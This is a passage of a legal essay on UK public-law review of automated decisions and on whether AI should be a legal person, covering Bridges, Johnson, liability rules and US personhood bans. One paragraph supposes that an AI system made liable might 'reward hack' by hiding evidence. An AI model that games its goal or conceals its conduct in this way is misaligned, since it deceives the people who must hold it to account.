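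*Bridges v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in the same month, involved software that really was hard to inspect. The police used live facial recognition to compare people passing CCTV cameras with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, lost at first but won his appeal, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras. Sales explains in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025) that this breached the right to respect for private life.

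The other main reason is closer to the risk-creation model. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the police had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal the exact make-up of its training data, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the police. They were at fault for using the software without finding out, either themselves or through independent verification, whether it was biased, so Bridges did not have to prove that it was.

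The ruling requires public bodies to check software that its makers may not let them see. In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), Sales used *Bridges* to argue again for an expert commission. He added that public bodies could ask the commission for an opinion or a certificate before adopting a system. He did not repeat the comparison with a constitutional court. He also developed his "advanced search option" into a process with several stages. The program would reconsider the case using a longer form, and a human would take over if the person was still dissatisfied.

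Courts can review a system without such a body when the problem is visible. In *Johnson*, another 2020 case, a computerised benefit system counted two monthly salaries in one month if a claimant's payday moved because of a weekend or bank holiday, and so cut their benefit sharply. The government argued that it needed a simple rule to automate millions of payments, but the Court of Appeal held the system irrational. The rule was written into the regulations, so the judges could see the fault without reading code.

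Parliament has since acted on individual decisions, though not quite as Lord Sales proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions entirely by computer, but requires them to tell people about significant decisions made this way and let those people respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards cover only decisions that use personal data. In November 2025, Sales was still recommending test cases for group challenges, and he noted that the court that hears claims against public bodies had no formal process for examining many cases about one algorithm together.

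By then Sales mentioned his proposed algorithm commission only in a footnote, where he suggested that courts might refer possible systemic problems to it. No UK body had the general powers he had described. In August 2025 he said that the UK had no Act specifically about AI and relied on existing law, existing regulators and unenforceable guidance. In December HSF Kramer (2025) reported that there was still no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state. The Information Commissioner can demand information from organisations, but only to enforce data protection and related laws. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill to make public authorities assess their algorithms, and it reached its second reading in the House of Lords.

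The rules for driverless cars are perhaps the closest match. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, officials will examine a vehicle before it drives itself on the road, monitor how such vehicles perform, and demand information from the company responsible. But a government department can still introduce a program for assessing welfare claims without an outside expert reading its code.

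## Whether a machine should be a legal person

Strict liability and the insurance rules for driverless cars make an existing person or company pay for harm a machine causes. A legislature could instead give the machine legal personality, so that a court could hold the machine itself liable. Lord Sales discussed this option near the end of the lecture and thought lawyers should weigh the merits of each approach before anyone made a final decision.

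### The proposals Lord Sales compared

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (resolution quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personality). Many AI and robotics experts signed an open letter calling this legal status ethically and legally inappropriate. The letter had 285 signatures by July 2025, according to the Law Commission.

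Lord Sales cites Jiahong Chen and Paul Burgess (2019) for the suggestion that sophisticated AI with a physical form, such as a self-driving car, could be a legal person like a company. They see three similarities: both have a physical location, people create both for a purpose, and there are policy reasons for tracing liability back to other people or companies. But the first two are also true of a toaster, so the case for personhood must rest mainly on the policy reasons. Those reasons hardly require a new legal person, because a statute can make somebody else liable directly. Requiring a physical form would also exclude trading programs like B2C2's. Chen and Burgess doubt that one rule would suit every kind of AI, and Lord Sales cites them for the view that ordinary software in appliances may need only product liability.

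S. Solaiman (2017) would treat even sophisticated AI as a product. He objects mainly that legal personality would release creators and users from liability for serious harm, and that analysis in terms of rights and duties does not work for a machine. A legislature could meet the first objection by keeping creators and users liable alongside the machine.

Robert van den Hoven van Genderen (2018) takes a middle position. He would give personality to some systems, depending on how autonomously they function and whether society needs it, but might refuse it where responsibility can "be traced back to a legal person". This exception could exclude almost every system. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, every authorised car will have a company that answers for how it drives, so none of them would need its own personality.

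Lord Sales also mentions the objection that legal personality would cap the liability of a machine's creators or operators for what the machine does. Jacob Turner calls this the "Robots as Liability Shields" objection in his book *Robot Rules* (2018). It is an objection to limited liability, not to personality itself.

Lord Sales ended by saying that legal personality "could be used" together with other legal techniques, such as vicarious liability and compulsory insurance, but he did not say that it should be used. He called these techniques familiar ways of distributing risk.

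### A company, a temple and a river

On insurance, Lord Sales cites Lord Hodge, then a fellow justice, who had lectured on financial technology in Edinburgh in March 2019. In the text published by the UK Supreme Court (2019), Lord Hodge saw "no reason in principle" why the law could not make a computer a legal person. The state would register the machine, and either the machine or its owner would need insurance against third-party claims. A bank could own the machine, and the machine could own any intellectual property it created. Regulation could still make the bank responsible for malfunctions, for instance if the bank had helped to design the algorithm. Lord Hodge presented this as one option and thought such changes needed legislation.

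His main precedent was the company. In *Salomon v Salomon*, reported in 1897, a bootmaker sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. After the company failed, the House of Lords held that it was a separate person and that he was not liable for its debts. The case shows that the law will recognise a separate legal person even when one human controls it completely. It also shows why people worry about liability shields, because some of the company's creditors went unpaid.

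Lord Hodge's other example was a ruined Indian temple, "little more than a pile of stones". In 1991 the English Court of Appeal accepted that the temple was a person under Indian law and could claim a bronze statue through a human representative. The Law Commission adds the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017. Two human guardians act on its behalf.

These precedents answer the objection that a legal person must be able to think, since neither a temple nor a river can. But lawmakers had a particular purpose each time. The temple's status let people protect its property, and the river's was part of a settlement with Māori, not a way for flooded farmers to sue it. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that most legal systems could give AI personality, but that none must and all should refrain for now.

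Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails because a company is a group of people who ultimately make its decisions. When a director signs a lease, the law attributes the signature to the company. Attribution can be stricter in criminal law, where judges traditionally looked for a person who was the company's "directing mind and will". Since a 2023 Act, a senior manager's offence can also count as the company's for certain economic crimes. An AI system, by contrast, would act itself, sometimes in ways its makers could not explain.

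Personality is still possible despite this difference. In one respect a robot is a better candidate than a temple, because it does things. The difference matters more once personality has been granted. A court can fine a company's directors, ban them from running companies or, for some crimes, send them to prison, and most directors want to avoid these penalties. A machine acting alone has no such people behind it unless the law requires some. If it does, the result is much like a company that owns a robot, which anyone can already set up.

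A machine is also harder to count than a company, which has one entry in a register. The same AI model may run as thousands of copies at once, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the legal person was the model, each copy or the body that a copy controls. Registration would work best for Lord Hodge's purposes if each machine stayed in one place and ran one program.

### The argument for personality

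The usual argument for giving AI legal personality starts with harm for which no existing person is liable. The Law Commission lists filling such gaps first among the reasons in favour. However, not every gap needs filling, and where one does, Parliament can make an owner or insurer pay, as it has for driverless cars.

When a dog bites a postman, the postman claims against its owner. This undermines supporters' further argument that a machine is the natural defendant because it did the harm. A machine also doesn't need legal personality to do business. Chesterman points out that American legislation already recognises contracts that electronic agents make, without treating the agents as persons. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected the idea that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity and treated it as part of the airline's website.

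The argument also depends on the machine being able to pay. Chesterman calls its liability "an empty formality" if it owns nothing. Somebody would have to give it money or buy it insurance, and the law would need rules to stop that person from taking the money back. The Law Commission lists the complexity of letting AI hold funds and assets as one reason against legal personality.

Another claim is that making AI systems liable would make them safer, because, as the Law Commission suggests, the law could then give them an incentive to avoid liability. This would work only if losing money affected how a system behaved, and developers who can train a system to avoid losing money can presumably train it to avoid accidents directly. The incentive might even backfire, because a system whose goal was to avoid liability might learn to hide the evidence. This would be an example of what the Law Commission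 elsewhere in the paper calls "reward hacking", in which a system achieves its goal in a way that its developers did not intend.

The remaining reason in favour is that personality could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. The first reason against, that it could shield developers from accountability, describes the same effect from the victim's side. Some protection may be worthwhile if it brings useful machines to market, but the people whom the machines injure then bear some of the losses from innovation.

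### A robot with £1 million of insurance

Vicarious liability might remove the shield. To hold an employer liable for an injury caused by an employee, a court ordinarily has to find that the employee committed a wrong, which for carelessness means breaking a duty of care, and that the relationship and the work were closely enough connected to the wrong. The injured person can usually sue the employee too. In 1953, however, the Court of Appeal held an employer liable to a woman whose husband, a fellow employee, had carelessly injured her, even though wives could not then sue their husbands for this.

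A robot, like the courier firm's van, owes nobody a duty unless the law makes it a person. Even then, Parliament would have to say that owning a robot is enough like employing a person. The courts would also need a standard of care. The Law Commission notes that it is unclear whether to compare an AI system with a reasonable professional if it is better than humans at some things and worse at others.

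Suppose a warehouse firm registers its robot as a legal person and insures it for £1 million. The robot drives into a gas pipe that a careful worker would have avoided, and the fire does £3 million of damage to neighbouring businesses. The robot has no money of its own. The table shows who bears the loss, assuming the firm can pay and any liability insurance is capped at £1 million.

| Legal rule | Insurer | Owner | Neighbours |
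|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is a person and only the robot is liable | £1 million | Nothing | £2 million |
| The robot is a person and its owner is vicariously liable | £1 million | £2 million | Nothing |
| The robot is not a person and its owner is strictly liable | £1 million | £2 million | Nothing |
| The robot is not a person and its owner, who was careful, is liable only for carelessness | Nothing | Nothing | £3 million |

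If only the robot is liable, the firm keeps the profits from using it while its neighbours bear £2 million of the damage. Vicarious liability would make the firm pay that £2 million, but so would strict liability, without making the robot a person. Parliament could also copy vicarious liability more closely, by making owners liable whenever a machine does something that would have been a wrong if an employee had done it.

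The neighbours do better with personality than under ordinary negligence, because they recover £1 million instead of nothing. But this is mostly because of the insurance, which Parliament could also require without granting personality. A larger policy would reduce the shortfall, but Lord Hodge thought it would be hard to decide how large it should be. Compulsory motor insurance covered property damage only up to £1.2 million, and a financial program could lose far more. He also wondered how many insurers would offer cover without standard products and a certification process.

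The firm could get much the same protection today by putting the robot in a separate company with few assets. In a 1966 New York case, *Walkovszky v Carlton*, a taxi owner had reportedly divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough on its own to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Legal personality for robots would therefore extend an existing problem, and could make it worse if registering a robot were as cheap as registering a company and courts had no experience of deciding when to hold a robot's owner liable.

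One advantage of legal personality is that a robot's money would be separate from its owner's. If the firm that owned the robot went bankrupt, the robot's fund could go to the people it had injured, ahead of the firm's other creditors. But a separate fund does not strictly require personality. A trust could hold money for accident victims today, and Roman masters could give a slave a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*, although the slave was not a legal person. Chesterman discusses writers who compare robots to slaves, but he thinks the law of slavery is a poor model.

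Legal personality might matter more for a machine with no identifiable owner, such as a program that keeps trading on rented servers after its developer has disappeared. With no owner to hold vicariously liable, a claimant might want to sue the program for whatever it had earned. But the claimant would also need a way to seize the money, and if a court could provide one, it might not need to treat the program as a legal person.

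### The debate since 2019

The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, in a new resolution on liability. It said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems. It also proposed capping operators' liability at €2 million for death or injury, which shows that the law can limit liability without making the machine a person.

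The UK Supreme Court considered a narrower question in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). Stephen Thaler had applied for two patents, naming his machine DABUS as the inventor and claiming the patents for himself as its owner. Five judges, including Lord Hodge, rejected his appeal because the Patents Act 1977 requires an inventor to be a human being, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to patents for what it had produced. The court was interpreting the Act and did not decide whether Parliament should change it. Lord Hodge's 2019 scheme would not have solved Thaler's problem by itself, because a company is a legal person that can own a patent but cannot be the inventor.

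In July 2025 the Law Commission called legal personality for AI a "perhaps, radical" option and made no recommendation. It mentions Lord Sales's lecture only for his remark that AI and the law is "a huge" topic. If Parliament ever granted AI legal personality, it would have to decide which systems qualified, perhaps by their autonomy, awareness and intentionality, and which rights and duties they had. If owners received limited liability, the Law Commission would expect something like the rules for companies, which must register, name the people who control them and file accounts.

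The Law Commission doubted that any current system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality. But if the aim is to compensate people, it is not obvious why a system would need to be advanced, since the temple was a legal person without having any intelligence. Intelligence would matter more if the aim were to recognise that a machine deserved rights. Chesterman calls the first reason for personality instrumental and the second inherent, and finds neither sufficient for today's AI.

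He had already argued in a 2020 article that legal systems could create such persons but that nobody had shown they should. His 2026 chapter keeps that conclusion and also considers the possibility of AI that far exceeds human abilities. One response he discusses would let AI systems act for humans in limited areas, such as trading, without becoming persons. For the near term he prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for possible harm, though he would not rule out personality forever.

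Some American states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies "personhood", the usual American term, to AI, animals, inanimate objects and the environment. AI was only part of the reason. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the sponsor warned other legislators about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and robot brothels. Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), which forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, and also in such things as plants and the weather. Its definition of personhood includes the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so the law seems to exclude even a limited status like a company's. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, is challenging the Utah law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*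 (2025).

Tennessee adopted a milder law in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the law excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes. The House passed it by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6. The law settles how to read the statutes, but does not expressly forbid courts or officials to recognise an AI as a person in other ways. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators replaced a proposed ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the state's 2023 law, although that law is sometimes described as a ban too.

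Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and the bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI" (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) does not show that it became law. In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed that AI should be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

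Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, objects that these laws have no expiry date and no way to account for new science. He suggests that they could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed them. A more immediate problem for liability is that banning legal personality for machines does not make anybody else liable. A ban stops a company from blaming a robot as a separate legal person, but if the law requires carelessness and the company was careful, the victim still gets nothing.

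The bans also do not cover companies. Liebman cites an article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of AI-operated companies. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *The Rights Monster*, arguing that granting personhood to frontier AI would be disastrous and discussing "machine corporations" as part of the problem. In the UK, every company must have at least one human director, so a court has somebody to question, although the director may have done little more than approve an AI system's recommendations.
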